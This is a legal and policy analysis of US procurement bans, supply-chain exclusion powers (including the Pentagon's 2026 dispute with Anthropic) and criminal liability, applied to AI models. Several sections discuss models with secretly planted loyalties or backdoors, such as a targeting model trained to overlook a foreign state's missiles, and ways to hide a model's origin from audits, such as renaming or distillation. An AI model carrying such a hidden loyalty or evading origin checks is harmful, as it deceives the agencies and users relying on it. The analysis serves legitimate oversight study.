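Congress banned the entire federal government from using products from Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company, after reports linked it to Russian intelligence. The ban, in section 1634 of the defence authorisation act for 2018, has applied since October 2018 to anything Kaspersky developed or provided, even in part, according to McCarter & English's *The FAR Takes Aim at Russia’s Kaspersky Lab*. It also covers other companies' products that contain Kaspersky components.

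Section 889 of the 2019 act covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, and from their subsidiaries and affiliates. Inside Government Contracts sets out the dates and wording of its two main parts. Part A, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying a product or service that relies on the banned equipment. Part B, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. For example, if a company sells office chairs to an agency and uses Huawei routers in its own warehouse, the chairs comply with Part A, but the company violates Part B because of the routers.

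Both parts apply only where the equipment is a substantial or essential component of a system, or critical technology within it. They exempt equipment that can't route user data or allow anyone to view it.

### What the vendor certifies

The clauses have changed numbers since 2025, when the government began rewriting its acquisition rules. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-23) for FAR Part 40* gives the current text, and the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) proposes to renumber the clauses again.

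| Subject | Before the rewrite | Current | Proposed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's statement about Chinese telecommunications equipment | 52.204-24 and 52.204-26 | 52.240-90 | 52.240-2 |
| Ban on that equipment | 52.204-25 | 52.240-91 | 52.240-3 |
| Ban on Kaspersky products | 52.204-23 | 52.240-91 | 52.240-3 |

By submitting an offer, a vendor represents that, after a "reasonable inquiry", it will not provide the banned equipment under the contract and does not use it. A vendor that can't say this must identify the product and its maker, and may explain why it deserves a waiver. There is no matching statement about Kaspersky, so a vendor that hid a Kaspersky component would break the contract's ban without having made a false statement in its offer. An FCA case against that vendor would probably have to rely on implied certification.

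The "will not provide" part of the statement about Chinese equipment might also be harder to sue over than the "does not use" part. It is a promise about the future, like Detroit's agreement to follow transit rules, while "does not use" is a claim about the present.

A vendor that learns during the contract of a banned product in its work must report it within 72 hours. It must also include most of the clause, but not Part B, in its subcontracts. A subcontractor may therefore keep Huawei routers in its own offices, as long as it doesn't use them for the government's work.

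The Director of National Intelligence can waive section 889 when that serves national security. The Justice Department has such waivers for phones in countries where no other equipment works with the local networks. Agency heads could also grant temporary waivers, but those expired in August 2021.

### How much checking is reasonable?

The rules define a reasonable inquiry as one that looks at "any information" in the vendor's possession, but it need not include an internal or outside audit. In its June proposal, the FAR Council applied this standard to all the bans and said it would reduce contractors' liability risk. The American Bar Association's *Mind Your Due Diligence* had warned that section 889 could lead to FCA cases while leaving companies unsure how carefully they had to check.

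The "reasonable inquiry" standard suits a chair company with a few invoices and equipment lists to search, but it would affect AI companies unevenly. A reseller that holds only a product brochure and a licence could complete the inquiry in an afternoon and learn nothing about how anyone trained the model. A developer holds the training data, the code and the access logs, and a literal reading would require it to search them all, though its lawyers would surely argue for a narrower one. The government therefore shouldn't use this definition in a certification about training.

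Even after an inquiry, the telecommunications representation is a statement about equipment, not about what the vendor believes. The Iran representation in the same provision includes the words "to the best of its knowledge and belief", but the telecommunications one doesn't. A vendor that searches properly and misses a Huawei router has still made an untrue statement, though not a knowing one.

### What the bans have achieved

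The best evidence comes from GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026), which examined six agencies with intelligence units. Four said they had found no banned equipment connected to their networks. In December 2025 the Defense Department found three devices, which it blocked from outside access, and the Energy Department found one possible device, which it was still investigating.

These low numbers are encouraging, but they don't show how much the vendors' statements contributed. In 2019 the Defense Department counted more than 300 cameras and recorders from the five named firms on its network, and over 1,000 more that weren't connected to it. Its 2025 scan covered only the edge of the network, so the two counts aren't comparable. Officials also told GAO that most of the unconnected cameras had probably reached the end of their service lives. Section 889 stops agencies from buying more of this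 equipment but doesn't require them to remove what they already own.

GAO asked the agencies to search only for the five named firms, because nobody publishes an authoritative list of their subsidiaries and affiliates. Manufacturers were also reluctant to reveal their own suppliers. Some companies sell another firm's equipment under their own brand, a practice called white-labelling. The Treasury discovered its banned cameras only through an investigation of Aventura Technologies, an American company that had sold them under false pretences. Aventura pleaded guilty to a fraud conspiracy in March 2024. Prosecutors had charged it less than three months after Part A took effect, so their case probably rested mostly on sales made before then.

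A second prosecution was more directly about section 889. In January 2024, federal prosecutors charged the chief executive of a company that sold Hikvision cameras to police departments, sheriffs and prosecutors in New Jersey. He had allegedly told them that the cameras complied and asked for Hikvision's branding to be removed. About $15 million of the $35 million his customers spent was federal money. Those allegations could probably have supported an FCA case. But there seems to have been no public FCA recovery over a false section 889 statement, so the threat of treble damages for such statements is largely untested.

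Contractors also complained about the burden of both parts. The FAR Council has proposed clarifying that an employee's personal phone, for example, doesn't count as the company's "use" of banned equipment. Waiting to ban a supplier also has costs. A congressional committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012 (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). Small rural carriers kept buying the companies' equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

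### From routers to AI models

Section 889 covers telecommunications and video equipment and related services, so a language model made by Huawei would probably fall outside it. The Kaspersky ban is a better template because it covers any software that the company developed "in whole or in part". The defence authorisation act for 2026 restricted the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek's models, but the standard government-wide statement doesn't mention AI models. According to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot, the administration could consider wider procurement bans covering both agencies and the companies that serve them.

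GSA first proposed a broad ban. The March draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American systems as those developed and produced in the United States and prohibited foreign AI in contract work, including any component that a non-US entity made or controlled. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* warned that this would extend to foreign open-source components. An American product could have broken the rule if it included one small component from a Canadian university.

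The June draft told contractors to "maximize" their use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and subject to its laws. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it also barred companies under an adversary government's control from developing or operating the core model. The draft was more lenient about incidental foreign components, such as open-source ones. This was a more sensible rule, but a vendor's claim to have maximized its use of American models is hard to prove false, because the vendor can usually say that the American alternative was too expensive or not good enough.

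The dispute then moved to open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July, Nvidia and more than 230 other companies signed a letter defending these models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The companies argued that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

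The final clause doesn't require contractors to pass the terms on origin and foreign control down to suppliers of open-source components or "fully open" models. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that a model is fully open only if its parameters, training code and data are all public. Most of the well-known Chinese models don't meet that test. But the clause doesn't cover developers that never handle government data, so missing the exemption may make little difference to many of the developers of those models.

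### How Chinese models enter American products

The House committees' November report shows that the issue extends beyond DeepSeek's own app. It examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Cursor's Composer 2 model was built on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees didn't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

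The committees compare these models with Huawei's equipment and want to keep them out of federal contract work. Their strongest argument is that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Running it on American servers keeps the user's data away from its developer but doesn't remove any behaviour already in its weights. A buyer who can't test for a hidden loyalty can reasonably avoid suppliers whose government might want to install one. The three companies' use of Chinese models is evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show that any of the models has a hidden loyalty.

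Congress would have to choose which part of section 889 to use as a model. A rule based on Part A would stop a contractor from selling an agency a product built on Kimi. A rule based on Part B would also cover a bridge builder whose programmers use Composer 2 to write its payroll software. The second rule would be far more expensive to follow and would protect the government only indirectly. Part A is the better starting point for AI, with a wider ban for contractors that write software for sensitive systems.

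### Where a supplier's name helps

Investigators know what to look for when a certification names a banned supplier. They can search a vendor's code for Qwen, read its download records and ask its engineers which model they started from. If they have the product's weights, they can compare them with Qwen's published weights. A vendor that renamed Qwen and certified that its product contained no Chinese model would be much like the camera seller in New Jersey. The government could prove the certification false without finding any hidden behaviour, and renaming the model would be good evidence of scienter.

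But AI models are harder to trace than cameras. By one count, Qwen already has more than 100,000 derivative models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to longform.social. Suppose a startup adapts Qwen, a second company combines it with another model, and a reseller renames the result. The reseller's files may mention only the second company, so its reasonable inquiry would find no sign of a Chinese developer. There may also be no payments to trace. In New Jersey, prosecutors could point to wire transfers to a banned firm, but Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

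A file's fingerprint won't reliably show whether a model derives from a banned supplier's model, because any further training changes the fingerprint. Comparing the weights should work better on a lightly modified copy, but it may fail if a developer used a Chinese model only to write training examples for a new one, because the two models could then share no weights.

The developer usually knows whether it used a listed model, so the statement should come from the developer and concern past facts: "We did not start from the weights of any model on this list, or deliberately train on its outputs." The word "deliberately" matters because text from Chinese models is now widespread on the public web, and a developer could collect some by accident.

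Even a perfect record of origin wouldn't reveal a disloyal insider. The rewritten acquisition rules in *FAR Overhaul* define supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "maliciously introduce unwanted functionality". That definition covers an engineer in California as well as a ministry in Beijing. But in the standard statements, vendors report only on listed suppliers and business with certain countries, not on what their own staff did.

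If the vendor in the hypothetical contract built its model from scratch in the United States, it could truthfully certify in all three versions that it used no banned supplier, even if the engineer in version A secretly worked for China.

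## When can the government exclude a supplier it distrusts?

An agency may distrust a vendor that uses no banned supplier and has signed no statement the agency can prove false. The agency can buy from someone else, but it may also want to keep other agencies and its own contractors from using the vendor's products. Suspension and debarment let the government exclude companies and people whose conduct makes them unsafe to deal with. Separate national-security powers let it exclude a supplier it considers a supply-chain risk, sometimes without warning. In 2026 the Pentagon used those powers against Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, after a disagreement over contract terms.

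### Suspension and debarment

Suspension excludes a company or person temporarily, usually while an investigation or prosecution continues. Debarment lasts for a fixed period, generally no more than three years. Both normally apply across the whole executive branch.

The government can exclude a contractor that lacks "present responsibility", meaning one it cannot safely do business with now. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, officials may exclude a contractor only to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. A company that committed fraud four years ago may therefore stay eligible if it has fired the culprits and rebuilt its controls, while one with no convictions may lose eligibility if it still employs the people who falsified its test results.

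An official can debar a contractor because of a conviction or civil judgment for fraud, false statements or similar dishonesty. Without a conviction or judgment, the official needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. The grounds include wilfully breaking a contract, a senior manager's knowing failure to report credible evidence of an FCA violation, and anything else serious enough to affect the contractor's present responsibility.

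Suspension requires only an immediate need to protect the government and "adequate evidence", meaning enough to support a reasonable belief that misconduct occurred. An indictment is sufficient evidence. The suspension takes effect at once, and the contractor has 30 days to respond. If nobody starts legal proceedings, the suspension normally ends within 12 months, or 18 if the Justice Department asks for more time. In the hypothetical contract, an audit that found signs of a loyalty, together with missing training logs, might justify a suspension long before the government could prove an FCA case.

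Officials can attribute an employee's serious misconduct to the company if it was connected to the employee's work for the company, or if the company knew of it or went along with it. This test is easier to meet than the Eleventh Circuit's rule for FCA cases, which also requires that the employee acted for the company's benefit. In version A, an official could therefore hold the company responsible for the loyalty even though the company gained nothing. Officials can also debar executives and employees who took part in a company's misconduct, knew about it or had reason to know.

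Many cases end in an administrative agreement, under which the contractor stays eligible in return for reforms and outside monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP in November 2012, after the company agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The agency lifted the suspension in March 2014 in exchange for a five-year agreement covering safety, ethics and independent audits. In version A, a similar agreement could require the vendor to have two people approve every training change and to send its logs to an outside custodian. In version C, an agreement would offer no protection if it left the chief executive in charge.

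These exclusions apply to companies and people, not to models. A suspended contractor's existing contracts usually continue unless the agency ends them, so a disloyal model could stay in service for months after its developer's suspension. The agency would have to decide separately to stop using the model, as GSA's clause allows.

### Exclusion on national-security grounds

Congress banned Huawei's equipment and Kaspersky's software by statute, but under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018, officials can exclude a supplier without a new law. A council of agencies can recommend an exclusion or removal order. The Secretary of Homeland Security then issues the order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, or the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The same act created 41 U.S.C. 4713, which lets an agency head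 exclude a supplier from that agency's own technology purchases. An older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers exclusions for the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces.

| Power | Notice to the vendor | Evidence | Secrecy | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | When it takes effect, with 30 days to respond | Adequate evidence and an immediate need to act | Public listing; officials can withhold evidence to protect a legal case | District court |
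| Debarment | Before the final decision, though a proposal already blocks new contracts | A conviction, a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence | Public listing | District court |
| FASCSA order | Before the order, with 30 days to respond | The council's recommendation and risk analysis | The notice is confidential until the order; the council can withhold sensitive reasons | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
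| Section 4713 | Before the exclusion, with 30 days to respond, unless the agency finds an urgent need to act first | A joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs | The agency can withhold sensitive reasons | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Section 3252 | None required by the statute | A joint recommendation based on an intelligence risk assessment | The Secretary can limit disclosure of the decision | District court, but the statute restricts review if the Secretary limits disclosure |

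Before using section 4713 or section 3252, the agency head must also find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes the steps for section 3252.

The two statutes define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. FASCSA, like the rewritten acquisition rules, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

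Contract clauses to enforce FASCSA orders took effect in December 2023, according to the National Law Review, but the government issued no public order until September 2025. That order excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from the intelligence agencies' purchases and required the agencies to remove its products from their systems. It also covers other systems holding certain highly classified information, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The order formally bound only part of the government, but GSA removed Acronis products from its offerings within days. Contractors also can't supply the products to any other agency that adopts the order, according to Inside Government Contracts (2025).

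### The dispute with Anthropic

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the events that followed, most of which neither side disputes.

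Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk unless it agreed within three days. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

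The formal designation followed on March 3 under both section 3252 and section 4713. The Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it didn't receive the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it had sued.

The government's reasons came mostly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also objected to Anthropic's terms of use and its growing hostility in the press. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working when the Pentagon needed it. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did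 not object to that use.

Anthropic argued that the designation was retaliation for its public views on AI safety, and that Congress had written these laws to stop saboteurs. It also presented evidence that it could not alter, shut down or see into a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

### Two courts and two statutes

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She set aside the section 3252 designation, finding that it violated the statute and that the government had illegally retaliated against the company and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

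Lin found the government's conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company could therefore "manipulate" its product under the act even if it acted openly and with good intentions. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's views on AI safety were protected speech, but concluded that the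 Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition. He also held that any failure to give Anthropic earlier notice was harmless, because the Pentagon had since considered and rejected its objections.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and warns that the ruling could make FASCSA a tool of coercion. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

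On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20, while the petition was still pending, that the full court would probably rehear the case. At the start of December 2026, the section 4713 exclusion therefore still appeared to be in force, and Lin's ruling against the section 3252 designation stood. Both could face years of appeals.

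The judges also disagreed about how a developer could interfere with its model. Lin stressed that a deployed model doesn't change and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one. Katsas replied that the Pentagon needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes each of them in training. He has a point about hidden loyalties, because a developer with no remote access could still put one into the next version, and tests might well miss it. But the same is true of every AI developer, so it isn't a reason to exclude Anthropic in particular.

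A secret loyalty would probably count as a supply-chain risk under FASCSA even on Henderson's reading, because whoever installs one is subverting the product by deception. The government doesn't need the majority's broad definition to exclude a model it reasonably suspects of disloyalty. Section 3252 applies less clearly to version C, because lawyers could dispute whether an American chief executive who wants power is an "adversary".

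### When an agency can't do without the supplier

The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable risk and then planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The delay shows that exclusion may offer little immediate protection, but it doesn't prove that the fear was insincere, because a planned withdrawal can be safer than a sudden one during military operations. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Staff had to disconnect it from one system after another, and any replacement had to pass security reviews first. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost in the meantime.

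Demand for Anthropic's newer models also continued. By April, after Lin had temporarily blocked the wider ban, the White House was discussing the Mythos model with the company. Her order cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

If the Pentagon had discovered a real hidden loyalty in Claude, six months would have been dangerously long. It would have had to either keep using a model it knew was compromised or lose a tool its staff relied on. A vendor whose tool is relied on that much has little reason to fear exclusion, at least in the short term. An agency can reduce the problem by keeping a second developer's model approved and in regular use, though it then pays for two. GSA's rule giving agencies a period with the old and new models side by side doesn't help here, because it applies when a vendor replaces its own model.

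### How much discretion should officials have?

There is a good case for letting officials exclude an AI supplier on slim evidence. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model secretly serves a foreign government. That falls far short of a preponderance of the evidence, but no sensible commander would let the model help choose targets. Better proof may be unavailable because audits often miss hidden behaviours, and the agency may be unable to reveal its intelligence sources in open court. Failing to detect a model's hidden loyalty could also get people killed, which is worse than a company losing money because it was wrongly excluded.

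The D.C. Circuit reasoned along these lines in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference with military purchasing during a war. The Pentagon also has a legitimate interest in not depending on a supplier that might object to a lawful operation, whatever the supplier's motives.

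This reasoning justifies refusing to buy from a vendor much better than it justifies restricting the vendor's other business. A ban on unrelated business does little to protect the Pentagon's systems, but it can badly damage a company that has annoyed an official. Hegseth's announcement would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for customer service. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department later told Lin's court that the designation was narrower than that and that military contractors could use Claude for other work.

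Officials could also use the threat of exclusion to change a model. The Pentagon's public demand concerned contract terms, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But every developer trains its model to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, officials could treat a refusal they dislike as manipulation and threaten to exclude the developer until it retrained the model to comply. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or be designated a threat.

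An official might even demand that a developer secretly train its model to favour the official's own faction. If the developer supplied this secretly loyal model and attested that it contained no undisclosed modification, other agencies would have no reason to doubt the attestation, and the only official who knew the truth would not want to expose it. The developer might try to defend itself under *Escobar* by arguing that the government had known about the modification and paid anyway.

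The government should therefore need more proof the further an exclusion reaches. An agency should be able to stop using a model in its own sensitive systems on reasonable suspicion alone. An exclusion covering other agencies or contractors' unrelated work should require evidence about the particular product, a prompt chance for the vendor to respond, and review by a judge who can see the classified material. If officials asked for changes to the model before threatening to exclude it, they should also have to record those requests. The record would help a judge tell a security concern from an attempt to control what the model does.

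## Can executives and engineers be held personally liable?

When a company pays treble damages, its shareholders bear the cost. Three people could also be personally liable for a secretly loyal model: the engineer who altered it, the official who signed the attestation, and the executive who ordered or tolerated the change. Most of the statutes that apply to them punish deception, so the case against each depends largely on whom they deceived and what they knew.

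### Civil liability under the False Claims Act

The FCA applies to "any person" who knowingly presents a false claim or causes someone else to present one. That person need not have signed anything or received any of the money. In version A of the hypothetical contract, the engineer could therefore be liable even if the company isn't, because hiding the loyalty led an honest billing department to send false invoices. The government would still have to prove that the engineer knew the company was billing it under false assurances, or recklessly disregarded that possibility. This would be hard if the engineer had never heard of the contract.

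An official who signed the attestation in good faith is less likely to be held personally liable, because even if a court attributes the engineer's knowledge to the company, that doesn't mean the official shared it.

An executive who ordered the loyalty and knew about the government contract has caused the false claims just as the engineer has. Tolerating the loyalty is a weaker basis for liability than ordering it. In May 2026 a wireless company agreed to pay more than $17 million over broadband subsidies. An inspector general said its executives had failed to act even after learning of the fraud and being warned, but Gibson Dunn lists only the company as paying.

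Executives did pay in several other settlements in 2026. In June, two contractors, their chief executive and their president agreed to pay $21.3 million for allegedly using small businesses as fronts to win contracts reserved for them. In March, the chief executive of two welding companies joined a $10.5 million settlement over allegations that they overcharged the Air Force and Navy for work tables. The psychiatric hospital executives who joined the $32 million settlement in May also accepted a ten-year exclusion from federal health programmes. An opioid treatment provider's former chief executive joined a $10.2 million settlement over counselling that patients allegedly never received, so leaving the company doesn't end the risk. These are joint totals, so they don't show how much any individual paid.

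A signature matters most when the signer must have known the truth. In February 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the president of a metal-fabrication company, who had signed two pandemic loan applications. The applications asked whether any major owner faced criminal charges. The president, the majority owner, allegedly answered "No" while facing charges. An official who signs a statement about a model's training will rarely be in as good a position to know whether it is true.

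### What prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and for the main fraud offences they usually have to show that the defendant knew the statement was false. A careless signer could therefore owe damages under the FCA without having committed a crime. The table lists the charges most likely to apply to a false attestation.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
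|---|---|---|
| False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | A knowing and wilful lie, or a scheme to conceal a fact, that is material to a federal matter | Usually 5 years |
| False claims (18 U.S.C. 287) | A claim presented to the government by someone who knew it was false | 5 years |
| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | A scheme to obtain money or property through material lies, with intent to defraud, using interstate electronic communications | Usually 20 years |
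| Major fraud (18 U.S.C. 1031) | A scheme to defraud the government in connection with a contract or similar award worth at least $1 million | 10 years |
| Obstructing a federal audit (18 U.S.C. 1516) | An attempt to obstruct a federal auditor, with intent to deceive or defraud the government | 5 years |

Prosecutors can combine these charges. In 2024 they charged a data-centre company's chief executive with both major fraud and making false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements*. He allegedly deceived the Securities and Exchange Commission into believing that the company's data centre had the highest available rating.

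In version B, the official who knowingly signed the false statement is the easiest person to charge. Federal law also punishes anyone who helps commit a crime or wilfully causes someone else to do the prohibited act. A chief executive who has an unsuspecting subordinate sign the attestation could therefore be guilty of making a false statement.

### Fraud without an intended loss

A defendant might argue that the agency received a model worth what it paid. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for Alpha, a painting contractor that won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. He falsely said that Alpha would buy about $6.4 million of supplies from Markias, a firm that qualified as a disadvantaged business. Markias only passed invoices and cheques between Alpha and its real suppliers, and kept about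 $170,000 for doing so. Pennsylvania's transport department was satisfied with the painting, and Alpha made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

A jury convicted Kousisis and Alpha of wire fraud. The defendants argued that they hadn't tried to cause the state any economic loss. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions because the statute covers schemes to "obtain" money through lies, and a person obtains money even when giving something of equal value in return. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the victim is injured by spending its money in reliance on lies.

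Criminal liability therefore depends much less on the model's value than FCA damages do. If a court found that the agency had lost nothing in version B, the company would owe only penalties and costs, but the signer could still go to prison.

Under *Kousisis*, a lie is wire fraud only if it is material and money or property is an object of the scheme. Deceiving the government only to undermine something intangible, such as the public's interest in "impartial government", isn't wire fraud. In version C, the chief executive might argue that the goal was power and the $36 million was incidental. That defence would probably fail if the lies were meant to win or keep the contract, because money need not be the only object. An engineer who secretly served a foreign state and didn't care about the employer's sales would have a better argument.

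Prosecutors could avoid that problem by charging false statements or conspiracy to defraud the United States, neither of which requires a plan to obtain money. Conspiracy to defraud includes agreements to obstruct the government's lawful work by deceit, so it fits a loyalty meant to distort an agency's decisions. But it requires at least two people, so it doesn't apply to the lone engineer in version A.

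### Charges for planting the loyalty

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, fits an outsider who breaks into a training system better than an employee whose job is to train models. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search hadn't exceeded his authorised access. Another part of the act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by transmitting code, and damage includes impairing the integrity of a program or data.

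Prosecutors could argue that the company had authorised the engineer to train the model but not to corrupt it. They might also be able to use this offence in version C if the company installed the model on government servers, because the chief executive can't authorise damage to those servers. But it is doubtful whether a model that works normally and has a dormant loyalty is "damaged".

Federal sabotage law makes it a crime to produce defective national-defence material with intent to injure or obstruct the national defence. An engineer who trained a targeting model to overlook a foreign state's missiles could fit that description. The definition of defence material lists physical goods such as arms, but it also covers "all other articles" intended for defence use. Prosecutors would have more trouble with a general-purpose model sold to thousands of customers, and the offence wouldn't normally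 cover a benefits agency's chatbot. Intent could also be hard to prove in version C, because a chief executive who seeks power might want a strong military that obeys them.

Seditious conspiracy is a poor fit for most secret loyalties because it requires an agreement between two or more people to overthrow the government, or to oppose its authority, *by force*. A plan to seize power with secretly loyal military drones would qualify, but slanting an agency's analysis or steering its purchases towards friends would not.

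If the engineer in version A acted on a foreign government's orders, the simplest charge might be acting as its agent without notifying the Attorney General. That offence carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the model was defective.

### Accenture, Uber and SolarWinds

Three recent cases against people who managed security help distinguish lying about security from merely being responsible for it. The closest to a false AI attestation is the prosecution of Danielle Hillmer, a former manager whom a grand jury indicted in December 2025 over the Army's cloud platform. She oversaw the platform's security assessments at a contractor widely reported to be Accenture Federal Services, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ brings individual criminal charges for FedRAMP fraud*. She is charged with wire fraud, major fraud and obstructing federal audits. The U.S.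 Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) alleges that she told others to hide the system's true state during tests and demonstrations.

The indictment also alleges that a colleague repeatedly warned her that the platform didn't comply, and that an outside firm identified more than 100 controls and requirements that were not properly implemented. Security plans nevertheless described controls such as multi-factor authentication as "fully implemented". These details come from a June 17, 2026 order in *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, in which a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to make prosecutors list their allegations in more detail. Hillmer was then awaiting trial and is presumed innocent.

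If the allegations are true, Hillmer's crime was deceiving the people who checked the platform, and its security gaps alone would not have been a crime. A manager on an AI project would do something similar by showing assessors the logs of a clean training run and hiding those of the run that produced the delivered model. The company's interests can also differ from the manager's. Accenture told SecurityWeek that it had itself alerted the government after an internal review.

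Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* interprets the indictment as evidence that the Justice Department is willing to go beyond civil FCA cases. But one indictment is weak evidence of a general policy, especially when the allegations are this serious.

The conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, is final. He took the job in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier data breach. In 2016 hackers took the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to Judge McKeown's opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan and others pressed the hackers to sign a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as security research. Uber paid them $100,000. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted, although the 2016 breach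 had shown that some of it wasn't.

A jury convicted Joe Sullivan, a former Uber cybersecurity executive, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that he was sentenced to three years' probation. He argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he had a personal duty to tell the FTC about the breach. McKeown held in March 2025 that they didn't, because Uber had a duty to answer the FTC and Sullivan could be guilty of causing it not to. McKeown's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) records that the court amended its opinion that November but again upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court's *Order List* of June 29, 2026 shows that it declined to hear his appeal.

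Sullivan helped to hide a data theft that he didn't commit. Similarly, an executive who discovers that a rogue engineer planted a loyalty in an AI model, and lies to investigators about it, could commit a crime without having helped to plant it. A charge of concealing a felony would be harder to prove, because prosecutors would first have to show that planting the loyalty was itself a felony. Paying the engineer to sign an agreement that called it "research" probably wouldn't help, because McKeown held that Uber's agreement couldn't make the hackers' access lawful afterwards.

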